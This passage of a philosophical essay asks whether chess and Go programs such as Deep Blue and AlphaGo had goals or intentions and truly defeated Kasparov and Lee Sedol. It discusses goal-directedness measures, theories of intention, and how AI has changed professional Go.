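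*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) may explain why chess is easy for something that doesn't care. Chess is a *formal system*, roughly meaning that only its own pieces, positions and moves make any difference to it, so a machine with no concern for anything outside the game is at no disadvantage when playing. Haugeland accepted that a chess machine follows rules in two senses, keeping to the rules of the game and using rules of thumb to select plausible moves. He thought any explanation of its play would have to mention its internal reasoning.

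Kasparov wanted to win, but he would have left if the building in Manhattan had caught fire during the last game, because other things mattered more to him. Deep Blue's program compared moves only by their scores, so it would have gone on searching until the power failed. This difference doesn't quite show that Deep Blue had no goal, since a chess fanatic who stayed at the board through a fire would clearly have one.

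Haugeland could reply, correctly, that the fanatic has something to lose, but people also pursue goals they barely care about. A woman who fills in a sudoku while waiting for the dentist may not mind whether she finishes it, yet she chooses each number because she is trying to solve the puzzle. Deep Blue had nothing at stake, but that is a better reason to say it gained nothing by winning than to say it wasn't trying to win. A defender of Haugeland can insist that the woman cares about other things, and that a being that cared about nothing couldn't try to do anything. It is hard to find a human example that would test this.

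### The rook move in the first game

Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, Kasparov had a winning position. On its 44th move, Deep Blue played a rook to d1, which did nothing to help, and the game ended after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, said in a broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a completely different one at the last second.

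Campbell had already told this story to the writer Nate Silver, who included it in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. In the journalist Klint Finley's summary, a bug left the machine unable to select a move, so it picked one at random. Silver also claimed that Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence.

Two later reports have probably confused the faulty move in the first game with a strong one in the second. *TIME* connects the glitch with the second game and the move that led Kasparov to suspect cheating. Finley quotes a grandmaster's praise for an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", which can't describe a move in a lost position. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM fixed the bug before the second game, which also makes *TIME*'s version unlikely.

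We can be fairly confident that the bug existed, because Campbell was in a position to know, but much less confident about its effect on Kasparov. *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue’s historic win*, a news report on Silver's book, quotes Campbell as saying only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand" what Deep Blue could do. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, who retells Silver's version, adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. It is also a little odd that Kasparov would suspect human help behind the machine's next good move if he had just become convinced of its superior intelligence.

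If Silver is right, Kasparov was taking the intentional stance. He assumed that Deep Blue was trying to survive and was good at it, so he sensibly but wrongly inferred that the rook move had a point he couldn't see. The stance only works when the system is functioning properly. To explain a fault, someone has to examine the design, as IBM's engineers did.

People can make the same mistake about each other. Under tournament rules, a tired grandmaster who touches the wrong rook has to move it, and her opponent may spend twenty minutes looking for the idea behind the move. He has misread that move, but he is still right that she wants to win. Misreading one of Deep Blue's moves therefore doesn't show that it had no goals.

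The mistake does show a danger in using the stance to explain past moves. Haugeland describes an old complaint about explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, that someone can always invent motives to account for whatever an organism does. Kasparov could credit Deep Blue with as much depth as the rook move required. Prediction is a stricter test, and Dennett's account relies on it. Nobody could have predicted that move by assuming that Deep Blue wanted to survive, and this was already a reason to suspect a fault.

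With computers, we can also check what reasoning, if any, led to a move. Haugeland thought there seemed to be a definite answer about which reasoning a given machine went through on a given occasion. In this case, no reasoning had led to the move.

### Measuring how goal-directed something is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The paper measures how much better we can predict the mouse's behaviour if we assume it is after the cheese.

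The measure compares two predictors. One assumes that the mouse is pursuing cheese with whatever degree of competence fits its behaviour best, and here it gives an 80 per cent chance to a move towards the cheese. The other gives each direction 50 per cent. A predictor's score is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened, so perfect confidence in the right answer scores 0 and a coin toss scores −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the first score minus the second:

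(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The lottery that checkmated Anna also scores 0, which seems right.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. A program that always played to lose could therefore score as high for winning as one that always played to win. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. The maximum score also grows with the number of options. With 35 legal moves, it is ln 35, or about 3.6 per move. A program that always found the one best move would score about five times as much per decision as the perfect mouse, but this wouldn't mean that its goal was five times as strong.

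The two-handed devices that hid a coin from Anna cause a more serious problem. The counter and lever, which put the coin in the hand she has guessed less often, get the maximum score whenever one hand is the better choice. The device that picks each hand with equal probability gets 0, although this is the best possible play against a clever guesser.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace this kind of trouble to the measure's framework, which models one agent acting in an environment that doesn't reason about it. They imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the measure's use in chess, where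 every decision depends on what an opponent will do.

They also ask which goal a measure is supposed to find. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A game program's goal is easier to identify because people can read the objective in the code. AlphaGo's objective, for example, did not include the margin of victory. Deep Blue's goal is harder to identify. Its makers hoped that high evaluation scores would lead to wins, and in most positions the two goals predict the same moves, so its play alone wouldn't show whether it was pursuing wins or high scores.

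Looking inside a system may not reveal whether it has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. The researchers admit that the programs may be at fault, so the result is only modest evidence that goals are undetectable.

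They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only describes how well a model fits the system. This is little help to a sceptic about Deep Blue, since the argument isn't specific to machines. If it shows that Deep Blue had no goal of its own, it shows the same about the mouse.

### When a simpler explanation will do

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, wants to keep Dennett's method without making goals depend on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The evidence is strong when nobody can explain the system well in any other way. Political scientists, for example, can't explain how people vote without referring to what voters want.

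List thinks that an ordinary chess computer fails this test. One can describe it as following a rule that leads from each position to exactly one next position, without mentioning goals or choices. This explains its behaviour as well as saying that it considers the legal moves and chooses the one that best serves its objective, and it may be simpler. He therefore considers it an over-interpretation to call the computer a choice-making agent, and he says the same of a thermostat.

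The rule is hard to state, because nobody could list Deep Blue's reply to every position, and the only practical way to describe the reply is as the move with the best score. List concedes in a footnote that someone might then say choice is still involved. His argument works much better for a tablebase, which is a list of positions and results. He also allows that a system may qualify as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations become practically infeasible. AlphaGo, with its large networks, is probably closer to that than the simple computer in his example. List is also asking about free will, and something could have a goal without having free will.

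### Would it still give up the queen?

An intention requires more than a goal. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose roughly that an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had the other action been certain to cause the outcome too.

One of their examples is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car but didn't intend that, because he would still have started the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car.

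The definition also applies to a queen sacrifice. Suppose a program is playing White. The black king is on h8 behind pawns on g7 and h7, and a black rook is on f8. White has a knight on h6 and moves its queen to g8, giving check. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's only escape square and no longer guards f7, so the knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate.

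| Outcome | What if a safe queen move were certain to cause it too? | Did the program intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mate | White would mate and keep its queen, so the safe move would be just as good | Yes |
| The black rook stands on g8 | The knight could give mate next, so the safe move would be just as good | Yes, as a means |
| White loses its queen | White would lose the queen for nothing, so the safe move would be worse | No |

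If mate were certain without the sacrifice, a program that scores all mates equally would score the sacrifice no higher than the other mating lines, and one that also counts pieces would keep the queen. Anyone with a chess program can test a similar case by setting up the position with the black rook already on g8. A working program that searches for the quickest mate plays the knight to f7 and keeps its queen.

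This test separates things that the mouse measure treats alike. If Anna were certain to guess wrong whatever happened, the counter and lever would still put the coin in the hand she had guessed less often. Unlike a program that searches, they don't adjust to what the placement achieves.

By this test, Deep Blue intended nothing by its knight sacrifice in the last game of the 1997 match. The move came from the opening book, so the machine would have played it even if a quieter move had been certain to give the same advantage. The people who put the move in the book did intend something by it. The rook move in the first game was not intentional either, because it was chosen at random and no aim could have affected the choice.

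By this definition, step 3 is false for most of the moves that Deep Blue found by searching. But the definition is deliberately minimal. Ward and colleagues say it concerns the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from intentions for the future and from mental states. Their mathematics also covers only a single decision, so a whole game of chess has to be treated as one choice of strategy. It also assumes that outcomes can be good or bad for the agent. For a program this just means a higher or lower score, and Haugeland would refuse to count that as good or bad for the program.

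The sceptic can also say that an intention is a commitment. Deep Blue searched for the best move afresh on each turn, without being bound to the line it had rated best a move earlier. A person may also change her plan on every move, but she stays committed to winning even though she could give up that goal. Deep Blue's objective lasted the whole game only because nothing in the machine could change it.

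Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test of how far an AI system behaves like something with intentions. The test scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), commitment over time and coherence, and the average determines its level. A generous judge might give Deep Blue 4 for purpose, foresight and coherence, and 0 for volition and commitment. Its average of 2.4 would put it at the middle of five levels. But the average doesn't reflect the sceptic's view that the two zeros are enough to show that Deep Blue has no goals of its own. The researchers designed the test to help people decide how closely to supervise AI systems, and they say that nobody has validated it yet.

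### Programs that guess what the other side wants

None of this requires a program to know what its opponent intends, and neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo did. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do something closer to what people do.

Before each move, the model writes down its guesses about what the opponent was trying to do with its last move and what the opponent expects the model to do now. It also writes down its own intention and its prediction of the opponent's next move. During training, it plays against another language model that writes the same kinds of statements. A judge, also a language model, compares the first model's guesses about the opponent with what the opponent wrote and did. The training rewards accurate guesses as well as good results in the game.

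The trained model's normalised scores, which are not percentages of games won, were much higher than the original's. When it moved first at tic-tac-toe against a search program that ran 100 simulations per move, it scored 91, compared with 65 before training. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, its score when moving first rose from 71 to 94. It also improved at Connect Four, which it had not practised, but only from 63 to 70 when moving first against the weaker of two search programs.

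Writing the statements was not enough to produce the improvement. In a small cooperative card game, a model that wrote them but got no reward for accurate guesses did no better than the baselines. The researchers report this comparison only for that game, where the other player is a partner, so it is weak evidence about reading a rival.

The model seems to meet a condition that Deep Blue and AlphaGo did not, because it represents an opponent's intentions, at least in words. Leela's odds-giving programs do less, since they only allow for a player who makes mistakes. But the games were very simple, and perfect play at tic-tac-toe doesn't need a theory about the opponent. The model also played against programs, not people. When it wrote down what a search program was trying to do, it was in effect taking the intentional stance towards a machine that, according to the sceptic, wasn't trying to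 do anything.

Representing someone else's intentions is also different from having one's own. A coach, for example, can understand both players' plans without intending to carry out either. The model does write down its own intent, but this doesn't show that it is committed to it, because the judge uses the statement only to mark the other player's guesses and never compares it with the model's own later moves. A model could therefore announce an attack and then make a quiet defensive move without losing marks. The agents on the simulated island showed better signs of commitment, such as when one cancelled its own juggling record, though they had no opponent.

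Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a way to test whether a model's stated intention guides its play. A researcher could prompt the model for a statement of what it intends, then change the position so that a different move would achieve the same thing while giving up less. If the model switches to that move, there is some reason to think the stated intention was guiding its play; if not, the statement probably had little to do with the move.

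## What the human player loses

Kasparov and Lee Sedol seem to have lost a good deal, even though Deep Blue and AlphaGo gained nothing by winning. Anyone who says no program has defeated a person still has to explain what happened to the two players.

People can lose a game that nobody wins, as they do at patience, so a defeat doesn't need a victor in the way that a purchase needs a seller. This can happen even in a game for two. Suppose a man playing chess with Anna by post sends her a list of conditional moves and dies that night. The next morning, she plays the moves his list anticipates, and its replies checkmate her. It would be odd to say that he won a game that morning, but she certainly lost one. He did intend to win when he wrote the list, but Anna's position would have been just as hopeless if he had copied it from a magazine without caring how the game ended.

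In Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes how unhappy almost everyone looks in a documentary about the Seoul match. One member of DeepMind's team said he couldn't celebrate. A reader commented that there was no reason to be sad, because AlphaGo had no understanding or emotions and so wasn't really playing Go. Even if the reader is right about AlphaGo, people can have reason to be sad without having been beaten by anyone, as a pianist does when she injures her hand.

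Kasparov and Lee could have lost the games, their standing among the best players, or some of what made their skill worth having. A player can lose one of these without losing the others. Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match in Philadelphia and was still the best player in the world.

### The game

Lee judged his losses to AlphaGo as a professional would judge any others. According to Chouard, who covered the match for *Nature*, Lee apologised for his play after the third game and said that he had never felt so much pressure. He had found missed chances in the second game, but thought he couldn't have won the first even if he replayed it. A person can feel humiliated by a vending machine, so the apology alone is little evidence that AlphaGo defeated him. His comparison of the two games is better evidence, because it concerns which of his moves could have succeeded against AlphaGo's.

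In a New York Times interview, reprinted as The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), Lee Sedol said that it was disconcerting not to have a true human opponent, and that it felt odd not to try to work out what the other side was thinking and feeling. The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports an interview with Google Korea in which he made the same comparison as the phenomenologists. He said that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm of a game between people, and that playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall. Yet in the same interview, he said he thought he had saved face by winning the fourth game. Hitting a ball against a wall offers no win that could save face, so Lee apparently thought that he could still win or lose against AlphaGo, even without the experience of an opponent.

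The Los Angeles Times suggested that Kasparov was beaten, in a sense, by his own emotions rather than by the computer. His nerves may well have contributed to his collapse in the sixth game. But a mistake in chess does no harm unless the opponent's moves take advantage of it, and Deep Blue's moves took advantage of his.

The French theorist Jean Baudrillard described the match as one-sided in a different way. Genosko (2017) explains in *How to Lose to a Chess Playing Computer According to Jean Baudrillard* that Baudrillard considered Deep Blue just an automated operator. He held that only Kasparov was a player and that only a player has an opponent. Opposition can be one-sided like this, although people usually think of it as mutual. For example, a burglar working on a good safe has something to overcome even though the safe does not. If Baudrillard is right, Kasparov could suffer a defeat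 that wasn't a victory for anything on the other side of the board.

### The standing of best player

Kasparov remained world champion after losing to Deep Blue because the match was not for the title, as Chabris points out in *Brave New Chess World*. But his standing was still at stake. Louis Gerstner, the head of IBM, had described the match as "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov", according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997).

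Losing a match doesn't prove that the winner is better. In *On Winning and Athletic Superiority* (1999), the philosopher Nicholas Dixon argues that a central purpose of competitive sport is to find out who is the better athlete, and that a contest fails at this when the better side loses. This can happen because of a referee's mistake, cheating, gamesmanship, bad luck, or a poor performance by the better athlete. The result usually still stands under the rules, but it is misleading about who is better.

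Kasparov's complaints fit Dixon's list quite well. He suspected cheating and said he was ashamed of how he had played in the last game. Sports Illustrated (1997) reports that he said at the press conference after the match that his biggest mistake had been to accept IBM's conditions, which included playing on consecutive days. The margin was also small, and a draw in the sixth game would have tied the match 3–3. He could therefore accept that he had lost and still consistently claim to be the better player.

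Lee made a similar claim after a much clearer loss. "I don't necessarily think AlphaGo is superior to me," he said after the fifth game (Youkyung Lee, Associated Press, 2016, *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat*). But he added that people couldn't match the program in psychological steadiness and concentration. This weakens his claim, because steadiness is normally part of being good at Go. If a player regularly tires in the fourth hour and loses to someone who doesn't, people will eventually conclude the other player is better.

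Lee later applied the same distinction to his own win. CNN (2019) reported that when he retired that year, he said he had probably won the fourth game because of a bug. On Dixon's view, this would be a real win that showed very little about who was better.

Neither Kasparov nor Lee kept claiming that people could hold off the machines for long. Kasparov (2010) wrote that he would have liked his chances in a 1998 rematch, but that computers were always going to surpass people eventually. According to 김, Lee said in March 2026 that programs since 2020 have played Go at a nearly divine level and that he can't bring himself to question their moves. In August he told the Korean newspaper *Financial News* that he still regretted knowing so little about AI before the match, and that better preparation might have changed a lot. Lee's remarks are compatible, since AlphaGo in 2016 was much weaker than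 today's programs.

Dixon was writing about athletes competing with each other, but two sides' skill can be compared without a contest between them. A coach can tell which of two swimmers is faster by timing them in different towns. If DeepMind had shown by other tests, without a match against Lee, that AlphaGo was stronger than any human, his standing would still have suffered. A sceptic can therefore deny that AlphaGo defeated Lee and still agree that it was the stronger player.

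A player can also fall far behind another without being defeated by them. Lee, who stopped competing years ago, now says the gap between him and Shin Jin-seo, the leading professional, is like the distance between heaven and earth. At a conference in Seoul in September 2026, he said he would need a handicap to play Shin and blamed the gap on advances in AI, *Financial News* reported.

Whether someone is the best also depends on who or what they are compared with. Sprinters are compared with other people, not with cheetahs. Lee compared himself with programs too. CNN reported that when he retired, he said that even if he became number one through frantic efforts, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". His comparison is understandable, because the programs play the same game on the same board. But players can also be compared only with other people, and by that standard Shin is number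 one in professional Go, even though KataGo would usually beat him.

### Mankind against the machine

In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay for *Time* that May, Kasparov claimed that he had lost for others as well as himself. He thought IBM owed a rematch to him "and all mankind", and proposed ten games over twenty days, the Deseret News reported. IBM's team wouldn't commit to it. Lee took the opposite view in Seoul when his third loss settled the match, calling it "Lee Sedol's defeat, not the defeat of mankind". Chouard thought this might imply that Lee wasn't the best person to represent humanity, which Ke Jie had already suggested by saying that AlphaGo couldn't beat Ke himself.

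On a simpler reading, Lee didn't represent humanity. When a national football team loses, its supporters say "we lost", which makes some sense because the country has an association that picks the team. Nobody picked Kasparov to represent humanity. IBM, whose engineers are also human, invited him because he was the champion.

Van Gelder's *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* argues that alarmists and deflationists both make the mistake of treating Kasparov's 1997 loss as an episode in a single long struggle between mankind and The Machine. The alarmists believe that mankind has lost a decisive battle. The deflationists reply that mankind is safe because the match was no more interesting than a contest between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter. Van Gelder remarks that people lose to arcade games and pocket chess computers thousands of times a day and hardly notice.

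His main objection is that people and machines won't stay separate. He argues that Deep Blue's intelligence was largely human intelligence that its makers had abstracted and rebuilt in hardware. He thinks machines will get common sense in the same way, and that by then they will be so like people that a contest between them will no longer make much sense, and we will have lost our idea of ourselves.

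This part of the essay has held up less well. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and soon played better than the version that beat Lee, so a machine can become highly skilled without imitating people. Van Gelder thought that common sense might take centuries. Language models now hold ordinary conversations, though most people still find it easy to say which side is the machine. But his criticism of the alarmists and deflationists doesn't depend on that prediction, because a score of 3½ to 2½ describes a match between two parties, neither of which was "mankind".

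### A bulldozer at a weightlifting contest

Deflationists use other comparisons besides the helicopter. The best known is usually credited to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Washington Monthly (2003) reports, without giving a source, that he found a computer's win over a chess grandmaster no more interesting than a bulldozer's win in Olympic weightlifting. In another version, a runner has no reason to mind losing to a car.

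In Chomsky's version of the comparison, as the magazine gives it, the bulldozer does win, and he is commenting only on how interesting the win is. His version therefore doesn't support the claim that Deep Blue didn't defeat Kasparov, though people sometimes use these comparisons to argue that.

*IBM's Gambit Declined*, by Mickey Z, quotes Chomsky at more length. Chomsky says that whether machines play chess is a question about how to extend the use of a word, like whether aeroplanes fly, and not a question of fact. He separately considers whether a chess program could teach us anything about human thought, and answers "certainly not". Someone could agree with him about both and still think that Kasparov suffered a painful defeat. Mickey Z goes further and calls contests between people and machines utterly meaningless, comparing them to a dolphin racing a submarine, but Chomsky does not draw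 that conclusion in the quoted passages.

The bulldozer's lack of intentions can't be the only reason it sounds wrong to say that it defeated the weightlifters, though the sceptic might offer that explanation. If a driver who badly wants the gold medal lifts the bar with the bulldozer's blade, he still hasn't beaten anyone at weightlifting. Someone driving a car doesn't beat a runner at running either, however much he wants to.

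One difference between a computer playing chess and a bulldozer entering a weightlifting contest is the means the rules allow. Weightlifters must lift with their own bodies, as runners must use their legs. The rules for moving chess pieces don't specify how a player should think, so Deep Blue's moves were as legal as Kasparov's. A sceptic can answer that tournaments do restrict thinking, since a player who consults a program on his phone is cheating. On this view, a computer's calculation is like the bulldozer's engine. That is a good reason to keep programs out of human tournaments. But Kasparov agreed to play a computer, so he could lose to it, just as a runner who agrees to race a cyclist over rough ground can lose that race.

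Like the crane, the bulldozer does not oppose the weightlifters. It doesn't make their bar any heavier, whereas Deep Blue's moves kept removing Kasparov's chances.

Comparing a chess computer to a crane that outlifts a weightlifter is a poor argument that there was no defeat. It is a better argument that the defeat need not matter, because weightlifting survived the invention of the crane and people still admire good weightlifters. In his 2010 essay, Kasparov mentions a similar comparison between cars and runners, meant to reassure people that computers wouldn't make them lose interest in chess. He calls it spurious because cars don't help anyone run faster, while chess computers undoubtedly affect how well people play chess. Computers could therefore change the value of a human player's skill, for better or worse, in a way that cars haven't changed the value of running.

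### What the skill was for

When Lee retired, he talked about no longer being at the top. In 2024 he told The New York Times that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing, and that he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. In the August 2026 interview with *Financial News*, he said he had wanted to advance the technique of Go, show other players a way forward and inspire them. He couldn't do that once everybody had to understand and follow AI, and being a professional lost its meaning for him.

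These explanations are compatible, but the 2019 one is mainly about standing and the later ones are about the worth of the skill. He may have come to understand his reasons better, or he may describe them differently after years of giving talks about AI. He also joked in 2026 that he was the first person to lose his job to AI. This isn't literally true, because he quit, and tournaments still pay people to play.

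Lee's loss of meaning didn't require AlphaGo to be his opponent. Suppose a man spends thirty years charting a difficult coast by boat, and then a satellite photographs all of it in an afternoon. His charts are as good as before, and the satellite hasn't competed with him. But if he made them to help other sailors navigate, they have lost much of their purpose. Lee would probably have felt much the same if he had stayed at home in March 2016 and only studied the programs afterwards.

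He does not regret playing, however. Asked whether he would play the match again if he could go back, he said "of course", and called it a great honour to have been the first to face AlphaGo in such a contest. In the 2024 interview about tennis and the wall, he said he would learn Go again but might prefer making AI to becoming a professional player.

### The Master of Go

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks people had begun to take the worth out of such games long before a machine won one. *Rational Play?* (Feenberg, 2016) bases this argument on *The Master of Go*, a novel by the Japanese writer Yasunari Kawabata about a real match he had covered for a newspaper in 1938. An old master, Shusai, played a younger challenger whom the novel calls Otake. By tradition, the master would have decided when each day's play began and ended. The organisers instead used time limits and *sealed moves*,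 as in Western chess. To seal a move, the last player to move in a session writes it down in secret, so that the opponent can't spend the break working out a reply.

At move 121, Otake was short of time and faced a difficult position in the centre. He sealed a trivial move near the edge of the board that Shusai had to answer, which gave Otake more time to think about the centre. The move was legal, but Shusai felt that it had spoiled the beauty of the game. He then made several mistakes and lost. Feenberg says that the novel leaves the clear impression that Shusai was the better player, which would make the match a failed contest in Dixon's sense.

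Feenberg argues that a game is both a strategic exercise with a definite result and something people make together, with standards of respect and beauty that guide how they treat the result. He doesn't think the tradition was irrational or Shusai's strategy inferior. He objects that modern organisation leaves only the result. He calls this reduction to "mere winning" a disaster and says that it "prepares the triumph of the machine". He seems to mean that a machine can produce results but can't take part in the shared side of the game, so it can replace human players only where people have stopped caring about that side.

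AlphaGo's objective fits this description almost perfectly, because it counted only whether the program won. Lee's ideal of Go was much closer to Shusai's. He told Google Korea that he had learned it as an art in which two people create a single masterpiece. But to win the fourth game in Seoul, he had to play more like Otake. He said in March 2026 that the winning move went directly against his philosophy and beliefs, and that it was the only time he had knowingly played such a move.

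Lee's case also creates a problem for Feenberg. If the machine's triumph depends on reducing Go to its results, someone who loved Go as an art should have had the least to lose, but Lee seems to have lost more than most. A defender of Feenberg could say that the world around Lee had already reduced Go to its results, so his art no longer counted for much once a program got better ones. That may be partly true, but Lee says he missed discovering and showing the way, which is neither just winning nor courtesy between players. A program that finds better moves can take some of that away, however respectfully players treat one another.

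Some people in Seoul saw more in the match than its result. Chouard quotes the commentator Michael Redmond, who said that DeepMind's team had "created a work of art", and the professional player Cho Hyeyeon, who said that she loved AlphaGo and wanted to learn from it.

### How professionals play now

Professionals kept working at their skill, which suggests that programs had not simply made it pointless. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths, 2023) examined how they responded, using more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021.

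The researchers used a superhuman Go program to judge each move. It estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it rated best. If the estimates are 49 and 52 per cent, the human move lowered the player's chance by three percentage points compared with the program's move. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. By this measure, professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often made new moves, which nobody had made in the same situation in earlier recorded games, and these became more strongly associated with good decisions.

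The timing makes it likely that the programs caused much of the improvement, though the study didn't assign some players to train with AI and others to train without it. The measure is also biased, because it scores moves with the same kind of program that professionals now study. A player who memorises the moves the program rates highest will score well even if he doesn't understand why they work. Lee has complained that studying Go with AI is like looking at the answer sheet. The increase in new moves is some evidence that players don't only copy each other, but a move that is new to the records may have come from a program.

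Accounts also differ on who benefits. Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after such a program became publicly available. The moves improved most early in the game. Players of all levels gained, but weaker players gained more than stronger ones, and younger players more than older ones. Lee says that AI has widened the gaps between professionals, because a player who understands even three out of ten of a program's moves can reach the top ranks. Both could be right, since the early gains may have come from avoiding mistakes that a program makes obvious, which would help weaker players most, while the later ones depend on understanding moves that few people can explain.

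Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later*, a piece for the blog of Google, which owns DeepMind, that students can learn far more from games that AI has played. By September 2026 he was saying that players who had studied the programs for years had begun to play a human kind of Go again. This would be hard to confirm with the measure that Shin and colleagues used. If a professional chooses a move because it suits her style and the program rates another move higher, the difference counts against her, whether she has made a mistake or has just stopped following the program.
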